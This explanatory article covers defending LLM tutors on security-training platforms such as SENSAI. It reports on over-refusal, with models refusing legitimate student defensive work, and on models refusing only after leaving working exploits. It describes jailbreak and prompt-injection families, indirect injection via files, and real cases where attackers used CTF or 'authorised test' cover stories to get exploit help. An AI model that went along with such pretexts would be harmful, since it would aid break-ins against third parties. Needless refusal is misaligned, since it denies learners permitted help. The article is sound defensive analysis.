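# Protecting language-model assistants in hands-on security training against jailbreaks

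## Language-model assistants in hands-on security training

A training assistant is a language model that a university, company or online platform deploys to help learners during practical security exercises. Learners work on a prepared computer system and type questions into a chat window when they get stuck. The model is usually instructed to give hints and explanations but leave the solving to the learner. Many of the exercises are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which learners break into the system to find a hidden string, the flag, and submit it as proof. Course operators use these models mostly because the exercises are open-ended, beginners need a lot of individual help, and a class of several hundred has only a few teaching assistants.

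SENSAI, the best documented of these assistants, answers questions on pwn.college, a free browser-based platform for students at Arizona State University and the wider public. *CyberMentor* (Wang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) describes a platform for cybersecurity students who cannot easily get advice from family, peers or professors. A Georgia Tech thesis, *Leveraging large language models to support individualized learning* (2025), presents an assistant for an introductory security course, with limits on the code it suggests. A University of Warwick review, *LLMs in Cyber Security* (2025), lists others, including CyberBOT, a graduate-course chatbot that checks its answers against the course materials.

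Learners take these courses to find out how to make systems do what their builders did not intend, and the assistant is another system they can try this on. Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili (2025), who built the AI tutor SENSAI, assume that students on a security course will try to jailbreak a tutor that hides anything worth having. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to break rules set by its training or its operator.

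The other difficulty is that honest requests for help with coursework can look like misuse. One pwn.college exercise has a web page that lists the contents of a directory by passing the visitor's text to a command line. The learner has to add a command to that text to read the flag. A learner who asks for help with this uses much the same words as someone attacking a real server, and a cautious model may refuse both.

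### How SENSAI answers a question

Learners on pwn.college work inside Linux containers on the platform's own servers, so the platform can observe what they do there. According to Nelson and colleagues, hooks in the Linux kernel record everything that appears in the learner's terminals, and a file-monitoring service notes every change to the learner's files. When the learner sends a question, the software bundles it with other material into a single request. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, list the parts:

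- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions, sent to the model with every request
- the conversation so far on this exercise
- the learner's new question
- the latest saved file and the history of the active terminal

The bundle goes over the internet to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the reply appears in the chat window. The system prompt tells the model to act as a Socratic tutor, ask probing questions, avoid giving answers directly, decline requests unrelated to the current exercise, and send the learner to the platform's Discord community when in doubt. It also contains the description of the exercise. The prompt's wording is public because both papers on SENSAI print it in full.

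The terminal and file feed lets SENSAI see a student's work, much as a human teaching assistant would by looking over the student's shoulder, and it seems to help. In the first year's data, learners whose terminal or files kept changing between questions solved the exercise a median of 3 minutes 55 seconds after their last exchange with SENSAI, compared with 7 minutes 20 seconds for sessions with no such context. Part of that gap may have nothing to do with the feed, since learners who keep working between questions may be stronger. Learners can switch the feed off, but Tompkins and colleagues found that they did so in only 4.7% of conversations. The model therefore receives text that nobody typed into the chat box with nearly every question.

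The conversation history does not carry over to a new exercise or past a restart of the current one. As a side effect, a learner who tries to jailbreak the tutor over many turns has to start again with each exercise.

The most important security decision in SENSAI's design was to leave out solutions. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a known-correct answer would help the model guide learners, but they excluded it because they expected it to invite jailbreaks. When they find information that would help the tutor and that learners may also have, they add it to the exercise's description, where everyone can read it. The rule that learners may know whatever the assistant knows about an exercise is easy to apply and transfers well to other systems.

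The early version hid one thing, a passage of "thinking" that the model wrote before each reply to improve the reply's quality. This passage could contain more of the answer than the learner sees, so an operator who copies the design should count it among the things a jailbreak might expose.

Leaving solutions out has two drawbacks. The tutor may be less useful on hard material, where it has nothing to check its reasoning against. In a survey by Tompkins and colleagues, 77 of the 168 students who had stopped using SENSAI or cut back gave its weakness on harder exercises as a reason, though nobody has tested whether access to solutions would have changed that. Leaving solutions out also doesn't stop a model from leaking a solution it can work out by itself, and the Warwick review cites work by Shao and colleagues in which language models outperformed average human participants at CTF challenges.

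### What students asked it

In its first year, SENSAI served 2,742 learners, who exchanged 178,074 messages with it over 15,413 sessions. The model cost $1,979, roughly as much as one undergraduate teaching assistant. Tompkins and colleagues then studied a single 15-week online course at Arizona State University in the spring of 2025. Its exercises counted for 80% of the grade, so students had a strong reason to want the answers. Of the 720 students enrolled, 309 took part in the study. They sent the tutor 142,526 queries in 25,261 conversations, covering 383 of the 396 assigned exercises.

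Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 of the queries by hand and developed a scheme that sorts them by purpose into 16 types. They then had another model, GPT-5.2, apply the scheme to the whole set. Its labels agreed well with the human ones overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was lowest, at 0.73, for the category that matters most here, the "solution request", in which a student asks for the complete answer to an exercise.

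Solution requests made up 4,984 queries, or 3.5% of the total. Debugging was more common, at 23.4%. The share of solution requests was 2.1% in the opening Linux module and peaked at 4.5% in the web security module.

These requests tend to cluster in certain conversations. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 11,692 conversations with at least four queries, grouping them by how one kind of query follows another. The model produced two groups of similar size. In "Reactive" conversations, students tend to paste code and error messages and wait for the tutor to find the fault, while in "Proactive" ones they ask pointed questions about work they have already begun. At least one solution request appeared in 25.8% of Reactive conversations and 11.8% of Proactive ones, and more than one appeared in 10.9% and 1.8%, respectively.

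I would not lean on the size of that gap.

Solution requests were among the inputs to the grouping, so a conversation with many of them was already more likely to be placed in the Reactive group. The requests did bunch together, though. One student sent six solution requests on a single cryptography exercise, with small variations, until the tutor had revealed enough for the student to finish it. Another asked for the answer outright after 13 debugging queries.

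Persistence works partly because the model is inconsistent. Similar questions sometimes drew a hint and sometimes the answer. Tompkins and colleagues read the tutor's final reply in a sample of 379 conversations and found that 55 of them, or 14.5%, gave a solution, although the tutor had no access to the solutions. Only five of these 55 replies answered a request for the solution, out of 11 such requests in the sample. The other 50 responded to something else, such as a request to check some code or a pasted error message. The researchers sampled from straightforward exercises, where leaks are easiest to spot, and they think the rate is slightly too high because students tend to end the conversation once they have the answer.

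The paper mentions jailbreaks only briefly. The researchers saw no systematic attempts to engineer prompts around the tutor's Socratic instructions, and they suggest that those instructions plus light auditing of queries could be enough in practice. However, they did not count jailbreak attempts, and their scheme of 16 types has no label for them, so an attempt would have been labeled as a solution request or something else. The participants had also opted in and knew that researchers would read their logs, so the study was poorly suited to catching misbehavior. SENSAI was also designed so that users would gain very little from a jailbreak.

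Other evidence supports the finding that jailbreak attempts were rare. Participants' median completion rates stayed within 4.8 percentage points of the whole course's in every module, so they were not an unusually able or weak group. Two people read 4,000 queries by hand and would probably have noticed if jailbreaks were common. This suggests that crude attempts were rare with this tutor, course and model. The study is observational, several of its authors built the tutor or taught the course, and it had no comparison group whose tutor held solutions, so it cannot show that leaving solutions out kept the attempts rare.

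Outside security teaching, Sunil and Thakkar (2025) report in *SocraticAI* that some users of their computer-science tutor tried to get around its reflective prompts or reworded prohibited requests for solutions. In their own controlled tests, Sunil and Thakkar also found minor weaknesses in the parts of the system that retrieve course material and manage context.

### Jailbreaks, injections and extracted solutions

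People use these terms loosely, which causes trouble when an operator has to choose a defence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately from misuse violations. Four terms are enough for a training assistant.

As defined above, a jailbreak gets the model to break a rule. In a harmless example, the system prompt confines the assistant to the current exercise, and the assistant declines to write a poem about football. The learner then wraps the request in a story, and the assistant writes the poem.

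Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. It is direct if the user types it. For example, a learner might type a fake notice from the course staff with an instruction to end every reply with the word "banana". The injection works if the replies start ending that way. It is also a jailbreak if the operator had a rule against this, and in practice prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap a great deal.

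Indirect prompt injection comes through a file, a web page or terminal output. For example, an exercise might include a text file containing an instruction for any AI that reads it to answer in French. The learner prints the file in the terminal, asks an ordinary question, and gets a reply in French, possibly without knowing why.

Solution extraction means getting the assistant to give the answer to an exercise when it should only guide the learner. For example, if the exercise is to decode a scrambled greeting and the assistant prints the greeting, the learner has extracted the solution. Learners can reach this goal through a jailbreak or an injection, but evidence from SENSAI suggests that they usually ask plainly, several times.

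Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, works with the same picture of the student as attacker, for a programming tutor. His attacker is a student short of time who can type into the chat and see the replies, and who has no view of the system prompt or the model's internals. He groups the attacks into six families:

- cancelling the tutor's instructions
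- assigning it a new persona
- using formatting to slip past filters
- escalating over several turns
- coaxing out the hidden instructions
- disguising the request in an encoding

He calls all of these prompt injection, although several of them are jailbreaks in the sense used here.

Maiorano leaves indirect injection out of his tests because, he argues, educational tutors mostly process what students write and retrieve any documents from trusted collections. That reasoning is sound for a programming course but not for an assistant like SENSAI, which receives terminal output and files by default, in a course where the programs producing that output may be hostile by design. A learner can also use indirect injection on purpose, by saving the text of an attack in a file and then asking an innocent question, which bypasses any filter that checks only the chat box.

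### Counting what a filter does

Operators often add a guardrail, a component outside the main model that checks its inputs or outputs. (Tompkins and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the Socratic instructions in the system prompt.) Three easily confused rates describe how a system with a guardrail performs. Maiorano's test of a filter on 480 artificial prompts gives the counts needed to calculate two of them.

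| | Passed the filter | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate prompts | 111 | 0 | 111 |
| Attack prompts | 171 | 198 | 369 |

The bypass rate is the share of attack prompts that the filter lets through, whether or not the model then complies. It was 171 / 369, or 46.3%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate prompts that the filter blocks. It was 0 / 111, or 0%, but this estimate is uncertain because there were only 111 legitimate prompts. A filter that wrongly blocked about 2.7% of such prompts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of blocking none of them.

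The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain forbidden output from the whole system. It cannot be calculated from the table, which records only whether attacks got past the filter. If, for example, the model behind the filter had refused 120 of the 171 attacks that got through and complied with the other 51, the attack success rate would be 51 / 369, or 13.8%, less than a third of the bypass rate.

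Maiorano writes that with no defence the bypass rate is 100% and all injection attempts succeed. The first claim is true by definition, since without a filter nothing gets blocked, but the second assumes that the model always complies. The SENSAI papers describe no separate filter, so the tutor's bypass rate is also 100%, yet it usually declined to give full solutions.

Per-prompt success rates also don't show how often a learner succeeds after repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13.8% chance of success, a learner who tried six times would have a 1 − (1 − 0.138)⁶, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but an operator should still ask whether a quoted rate is per attempt or per learner.

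A small false positive rate can likewise block many legitimate queries when students send a lot of them. Students in the SENSAI study sent about 137,500 queries in a semester, not counting requests for solutions. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would have blocked about 1,375 of them.

### The proposal to combine three defences

The Warwick review collects defences relevant to a training assistant. Section 8.4, on adversarial robustness, warns that learners in CTF exercises and simulations may try odd queries or hostile code, and that a model that fails to resist these inputs will misinform them or make harmful behaviour seem normal. Its evidence includes work by Tann and colleagues, who tested chatbots on CTF challenges and showed that jailbreak prompts could bypass their safeguards.

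The section calls for work on three measures an operator can take without retraining the model. Prompt sanitisation normalises, strips, marks off or rejects parts of the input before it reaches the model. Red-teaming uses authorised simulated attacks to find weaknesses. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a learned or stated baseline, such as a session unlike other learners' sessions. The review also mentions adversarial training, in which the model's developers, rather than the operator, train it on examples of attacks.

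The review lists all of this under future research. It tests none of the defences and gives no figures for how they would perform, alone or together. Maiorano has since built input filtering and a simple session monitor into one programming tutor. His benchmark used only single prompts, so the monitor had no session to monitor and blocked no attacks.

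## Deciding what the assistant should refuse

Sanitisation, red-teaming and anomaly detection all need a rule to enforce or test, so the operator's first job is to write a refusal policy setting out which requests the training assistant should answer in full, answer with a hint or refuse. Starting from what could go wrong works better than listing forbidden topics, because in a security course most topics on such a list are also on the syllabus. The operator lists what needs protecting, works out who might target it, and estimates the harm if they succeed.

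### What needs protecting, and from whom

| What needs protecting | Who might go after it | Harm if they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise solutions | Learners who are stuck or short of time | They miss the practice, and grades stop reflecting skill |
| Flags | The same learners | Credit for an exercise nobody solved |
| System prompt | Curious learners | Little, unless the operator has put secrets in it |
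| Other learners' questions, files and terminal records | A hostile classmate, or an outsider with an account | Loss of privacy, copied work |
| The platform's key to the model | Criminals outside the course | Attacks run at the operator's expense and outside its rules |
| People and systems outside the lab | A learner who strays beyond the exercise, or an outsider posing as a learner | Break-ins and theft that hit people who never agreed to take part |

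Good design reduces several of these risks before the assistant has to refuse anything. SENSAI's design, for example, leaves out solutions. A flag is safe while it exists only inside the exercise's container. Once a learner prints it in the terminal, SENSAI receives it with the next question, but by then the learner has earned it.

Most of the people in the upper rows are the course's own students, and few of them are attacking anything. Only 3.5% of the queries that Tompkins and colleagues studied asked for a full solution. The lower rows include outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers ranging from suspected state-sponsored groups to lone individuals, and concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it. In one case, criminals stole a company's AI keys (the strings that let software use a paid model account)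 from its software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A training platform also holds such a key. A thief who uses it to call the model directly bypasses the operator's system prompt, so no refusal policy protects the key, and the operator has to guard it like any other password.

### Teaching harm and real-world harm

Leaked solutions and flags harm learning, and the evidence that this matters is fairly good. Tompkins and colleagues cite a large experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on unassisted exams than students with no access. But this damage stays within the course, and staff can repair much of it by replacing an exercise or holding an exam. Real-world harm affects people outside the course, and staff can't undo the theft of their data.

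A request can spoil a training exercise without putting anyone at risk, or the reverse. A complete exploit for a practice program gives away the whole exercise but threatens no one, because the program exists only in the lab. Advice on running a standard scanning tool against a hospital's network could hurt patients, even though it gives away no exercise. A single strictness setting for "dangerous" requests will get one of these cases wrong.

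A little arithmetic shows how far apart the settings should be. Let p be the chance that a request serves a harmful purpose, H the harm of helping if it does, and C the cost of refusing an honest learner. Refusing is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If giving away a solution does three times as much damage as turning down an honest request, refusing is the better choice only when p is above 25%. If helping with a real break-in does 1,000 times as much damage, refusing is better once p passes about 0.1%. The multiples are invented, and an operator will never know p exactly, but the two thresholds are far enough apart that the difference holds even with rough estimates. When the harm is to teaching, the assistant can also give a hint. An honest learner loses little by getting a hint instead of the solution, and a dishonest one gains little from it.

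To assess real-world risk, an operator can use the Task Weaponization Score from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how models handle security requests that could serve attack or defence. The score runs from 1 to 4 and measures how much work would remain to turn a correct, minimal answer into actual misuse. At level 1, the answer only shows that a bug is real, for example by crashing a program, and an expert would still have to do major research to exploit it. At level 4, a competent engineer could misuse the answer after changing a file path or a command.

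The scale seems to reflect real differences between levels. Saebo and colleagues gave two models a working demonstration of a flaw and asked them to build a full exploit from it. At level 4, the demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and at level 3 from 14 to 17 out of 24. However, any two of the experts who assigned the scores chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether the level was at least 3 in 82.4% of cases.

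The scorers had instructions to ignore the requester's stated purpose, and the same approach suits a training assistant. The scale leaves out the target and is written for real software with real users, so an operator should rate each answer by what it would do outside the lab, once the learner has changed the target address.

### A purpose anyone can claim

Learners, defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the harm from such requests depends on who is asking and why, which a system cannot determine from the text of the request. A safety system can try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but the user may have lied about it.

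Attackers have already used security training as a cover story. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), an attacker linked to China asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. Gemini refused. The attacker then posed as a player in a capture-the-flag exercise, and Gemini gave help that could be used to exploit the system. The attacker reused this story in many later prompts about phishing, exploitation and building web shells (hidden pages that let an intruder run commands on a server). An Iranian state-sponsored group also met refusals, and its cover stories included being a student working on a final university project.

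Google points out that the CTF prompts would have been harmless from a real player. It also says it has since strengthened its classifiers and the model against attacks like these. Genuine players type the same prompts, so the stronger safeguards may block some of their requests too.

Other cover stories have worked. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes an investigation by OALABS, a malware research group, into a low-skilled attacker who used the coding tools Claude Code and Codex while claiming to be running an authorised security test. Across more than 1,000 logged sessions, Claude objected nine times and Codex once. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the objections came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. That request no longer fitted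 his cover story, but he had already broken into the companies by then.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on prompt logs that attackers left on their machines, describes a similar pattern across several models. Claiming to own the equipment was often enough to get help, and attackers who described their work as a CTF or bug bounty often got help with finding and exploiting flaws. In one case a model objected that a bulk-email operator was writing to strangers. When he replied that the addresses came from his own old website, the model accepted this and explained away the evidence against it. Talos gives no success rates, and its sample consists of people who were careless with their logs, so these cases show that the method works but give little indication of how often.

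A stated purpose multiplies the odds of misuse by how often dishonest people state it, divided by how often honest people do. If, hypothetically, attackers claimed to be students in 60% of their requests and real students mentioned their course in 30% of theirs, the claim would double the odds that the user was an attacker, and a general-purpose chatbot could reasonably be more cautious. On a course platform, nearly every user is a student, so the odds would be tiny even after doubling. "This is for a class" is almost always true there, but it is almost useless as evidence because the operator already knew it.

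### Refusals in a student defence competition

The harm of refusing honest people is easier to overlook, because a student who is refused usually goes elsewhere. The most direct evidence comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Scale AI. Campbell and colleagues examined 2,390 single-turn conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, drawn from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Since every prompt came from a sanctioned defensive exercise, they counted every refusal as a mistake.

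| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With offensive vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a stated authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| Authorisation removed by rewording | 13.7% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Offensive vocabulary means any of 11 terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A stated authorisation means a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side) or the name of the competition. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%).

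Surprisingly, the models more often refused students who explained that they had permission. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the explanation may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned to associate such explanations with jailbreaks, where false claims of permission are common.

These comparisons are correlations, however. Students may have been more likely to mention their authorisation when their request sounded bad, in which case the request itself could have caused the refusal. The groups are also small. The published percentages are consistent with 118 prompts containing offensive vocabulary, 36 of which were refused. Only about ten of the 118 would also have stated an authorisation, so the paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both features, would be based on five refusals.

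To test more directly whether mentioning authorisation causes refusals, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove any mention of it from the prompts while keeping the technical request. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, close to the rate for prompts that never mentioned authorisation. This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so some of the fall could come from trying again. The paper reports no control in which the researchers resent the original wording.

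The way the study counted refusals is a bigger problem. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained any one of a set list of phrases. Some of the phrases are plain refusals, but others are warnings that something is "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" harm. A helpful answer about malware or locking down a server might well contain such a warning, so the high refusal rates for malware analysis and system hardening may be partly due to miscounting. Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and counted 35% as refusals, whereas the program counted 50%.

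Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds, which is fair, but it isn't clear how far to lower them. The program flagged half of the 200 responses but only 12.2% of the whole set. They call the 200 a random sample, but a simple random draw from the full set would almost never contain so many flagged responses.

Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts would be refused. A classifier that used embeddings, which represent a prompt's overall meaning as numbers, scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only whether the prompt contained offensive-security terms or a stated authorisation scored 0.572. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a word that appears in about 5% of prompts can't help classify the rest. Still, most refused prompts contained none of the listed words, so telling students to avoid saying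 "exploit" would not have solved the problem.

### How newer models respond to a stated purpose

The models in that study date from 2024, and developers have since changed both their models and the filters around them. Defenders still run into refusals. When agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, frontier agents refused to help with critical parts of the response, according to Saebo and colleagues. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

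CyberDualEval tests ten recent models on 430 tasks, each built around a known flaw. Each task has three requests, for a total of 1,290 per model. The model must find and explain the flaw, then demonstrate it, then turn it into a working exploit, starting fresh each time. Saebo and colleagues count all the explanation requests, plus the demonstration requests at levels 1 and 2, as safe (587 requests) and the rest as risky (703).

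None of the models distinguished well between requests to refuse and requests to help with. Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the provider, refused every demonstration and every exploit, including the 157 low-risk demonstrations. They helped with 37.6% to 72.4% of the safe requests. The three open-weight models refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests.

Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of mistake in one score by adding the share of safe requests answered to the share of risky ones refused and subtracting 1. A fixed rule of explaining flaws and refusing everything else would score 0.733, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. A course operator who writes simple rules by type of request therefore doesn't give up any finer judgement that current models offer.

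To test whether a stated purpose changes the outcome, the researchers put a short paragraph before the request in 50 of the tasks. One version described a lab assignment for a graduate security course. The others described a company's own security team, a penetration test for a client with written authorisation, and a benchmark of the model's abilities. The researchers tried these versions on five models.

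Adding the lab-assignment paragraph barely changed how three of the five models responded (GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer of the 73 safe requests, down from 39 (53.4%) to 27 (37.0%), and still refused all the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the 77 risky requests, down from 42 (54.5%) to 16 (20.8%), while its help with safe ones stayed the same.

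A stated educational purpose now lowers compliance in one model, raises it in another and makes little difference in the other three. The evidence is stronger for Terra than for Opus 5.5, where the shift was 12 requests in a single run and was the largest produced by the four framings tried. The lab-assignment paragraph also mentioned an isolated test environment and a strict automatic grader, so it is unclear which detail mattered. An operator who wants to know how a particular model reacts has to test that model, and retest it after each update.

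The benchmark's definition of a correct refusal also needs adapting for a course. It counts every request for an exploit as risky, even though 14 of its tasks come from CTF challenges, where writing the exploit is the assignment. For a course operator, Terra's change of behaviour was partly an improvement, but the same paragraph would work just as well for someone who isn't taking a course.

Among the closed models, 99.5% of the refusals came from providers' content filters and automatic switches to another model, not from the models' own judgement. A learner's assistant can therefore refuse requests that the course's own policy allows.

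### Taking authorisation from the platform's records

If the learner's stated purpose is poor evidence, the operator needs proof that the learner can't simply type. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggested that users might have to prove, for example, that they are certified security experts before using certain capabilities, but noted that such schemes were still hypothetical. In Wybitul's more detailed version, a provider would sort sensitive material into categories, choose a form of proof for each, and check the user's credentials whenever an answer fell into one of them. If the classifier is unsure, the system could answer but keep a more detailed log, and if it refuses, it should tell the user what proof would unlock the answer.

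Wybitul presents this as a proposal and has not tested it. For a company with millions of anonymous users it would be a big undertaking. A training platform has a much easier job, because it already keeps the relevant records for other reasons:

- enrolment, which shows whether the account belongs to someone on the course
- the current exercise, which shows what the learner is supposed to be practising
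- the target address, which shows which machine the platform started for that learner

The target address is the most useful evidence for deciding whether the assistant should refuse a request. If the machine under attack belongs to the lab, it hardly matters who is attacking it. Enrolment is strong evidence that a user is a legitimate student at a university that has checked its students' identities, but much weaker on a site like pwn.college, which is open to the public, because an attacker could sign up. An account can also be stolen.

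The platform should take authorisation only from records that learners cannot edit, such as the enrolment database and the list of running containers. SENSAI's terminal and file feeds don't meet this standard, because a learner can save a file that says the instructor has approved a test of some outside server. The platform can still use the terminal feed to spot addresses that aren't part of the exercise.

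It also helps to make this check before the model starts work, since models sometimes refuse too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra refused only after leaving a working demonstration or exploit in the workspace. Talos describes a man building a tool to flood websites with traffic, whose model began to resist only after it had written the basic tool.

The platform then has to pass its decision to the model, and the evidence doesn't show how best to do this. Campbell and colleagues suspect that telling a model in the system prompt that it is authorised could provoke refusals, as a user's claim did, but they didn't test this. CyberDualEval didn't test it either, because it put its stated purposes before the task, where a user would type them. Until this is tested, a sensible approach is for the platform to choose between separate sets of instructions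 based on its records, and for the operator to try each set on a sample of real coursework questions. The instructions can describe the exercise and its machine in concrete terms and leave out any general assurance that everything is permitted.

Wybitul also warns that tying real identities to requests risks surveillance and leaks. A platform can limit this risk by passing the model only the result of the check. The model needs confirmation that the target belongs to the lab, not the student's name or number.

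### One request in three settings

A persistence mechanism is a way of keeping access to a compromised computer after a restart or a password change. Attackers depend on these mechanisms, and defenders study them so they can find and remove them. One suspected Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report automated persistence by registering its own devices inside its victims' organisations. A learner might ask the assistant for help with a persistence mechanism, such as getting a program to start again whenever the target machine restarts.

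In the first setting, the platform's records show an enrolled learner, a current exercise on persistence and the learner's own container as the target. Answering could do almost no real-world harm, so only the teaching rules apply. The assistant explains where the operating system lists its startup programs, asks what the learner has tried and helps debug it. It withholds the finished command because that is the answer to the exercise. If it gives the command by mistake, it spoils one exercise. If the current exercise were on cryptography, the request would be off topic, and the assistant could point the learner to the right module without treating them as a suspect.

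If the same request names an address that the platform did not assign, or the terminal shows a connection to one, the assistant declines to help set anything up on that machine, whatever permission the learner claims to have. It can still explain how the mechanism works in general and how a defender would detect it. The refusal should give the reason and a way forward, such as asking course staff to add the machine to the exercise's records if it is part of the course.

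Many of these cases will be innocent, because learners mistype addresses and some practise on a second computer at home. Home and laboratory networks often reuse the same private addresses, so a match with a general range proves little. The platform should instead compare the address with the one it gave this learner for this session. It should log a single mismatch without accusing the learner.

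The learner might also ask the question in a general chat, with no exercise open and no target, so the records neither support nor contradict the request. The assistant can explain the mechanism and its traces, as a textbook would, and invite the learner to open the exercise for practical help. It doesn't write ready-to-run code, because such code could be at level 4 on the weaponization scale, needing only a change of file path or address.

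That last point applies inside the lab too, because a learner can use a working answer elsewhere, and no record of enrolment or target will stop that. For standard techniques the added risk is small, since the same information is easy to find. A determined attacker also has better options than a course assistant. The open-weight models in CyberDualEval completed around 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check, and Talos saw one attacker abandon a censored model for an uncensored version that did the job without refusing. A training assistant that refused far more than its outside-address rule requires would do little to stop such attackers and would mostly hinder its own students.

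## Choosing the model and limiting what it can reach

The choice of model largely determines what the assistant refuses, where learners' data goes and who can change the safeguards later. An operator may decide to allow help with exploits inside the lab, for example, and then find that the model won't give it. The operator can use a commercial model through the provider's paid API (the interface through which software sends requests and gets replies), run a general open-weight model on its own machines, or use a model fine-tuned (trained further) on security data.

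| | Commercial model through an API | General open-weight model, run locally | Model fine-tuned on security data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Provider's filters block much exploit work | Few | Probably fewer than before the extra training |
| Privacy | Questions, terminal output and files go to the provider | Everything can stay on the institution's machines | Depends on where it runs; may also repeat private training data |
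| Cost | Payment per use | Hardware, and staff to run it | Training and safety tests on top of running costs |
| Who can change the safeguards | The provider, at any time | The operator | The operator, and whoever prepares the training data |

SENSAI uses a commercial model, which cost about 72 cents per learner in the first year. A local model needs a server with a powerful graphics processor, even when no one is asking questions, so it suits large platforms and institutions that can't send learners' data elsewhere.

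A commercial provider can change its filters in the middle of a term, and the operator may find out only when students complain. A local model stays the same until the operator replaces it, so test results remain valid for longer, but nobody else will fix weaknesses that attackers find. The open-weight models in CyberDualEval also refused almost nothing, so an operator who runs one has to enforce the rule about outside addresses in the platform's own software.

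### What commercial providers block

In a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists what its classifiers should block. These are separate AI systems that check requests for dangerous uses of the model, and they sort security requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing malware, evading security software and denial-of-service attacks, which the classifiers should always block
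- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, exploit development and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than an account should have), which Anthropic expects to block until it has better ways to limit them to trustworthy users
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, where Anthropic allows many requests but still blocks a large fraction
- benign uses, such as debugging, log analysis and "certifications and education"

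Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so some refusals of honest coursework are deliberate.

In the Arizona State course, the modules on the Linux command line and on encodings and permissions would probably count as benign. Problems would start with the web and binary security modules, which teach command injection and memory corruption, both forms of exploitation, and with the network module, which covers denial of service. Anthropic doesn't say which category applies when a student on a recognised course asks for help with an exploit.

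OpenAI set similar limits when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version handled defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) had reported two days earlier that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced security capabilities.

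Since then, OpenAI has opened a route for approved organisations while keeping the public restrictions. In November 2026, it listed standard safeguards on Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for everyone outside its top access tier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both 6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, presumably making them stricter, after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks.

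OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI applies this to individual users of an API, two classmates could get different answers to the same question.

### Whether students qualify for verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both loosen their safeguards for customers who prove who they are, much as Wybitul proposed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of the scheme now called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* works similarly.

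| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis and checking of flaws | Blue tier | Defense Access |
| Exploit development | Red tier, normally organisations only | Red Team Access, organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Critical infrastructure testing | No separate tier | Specialized Access, up to 25 users |
| Products for outside users | Not allowed under Daybreak | Not yet available if customers can prompt the model |

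Neither company lists teaching as a purpose of its programme. Anthropic lets universities apply, but a course on exploitation would need Red Team Access, which requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic describes the applicants for that tier as in-house red teams, testing firms and government teams. The 720 students on the Arizona State course would also exceed the 75 places. Anthropic bars denial-of-service attacks in every tier.

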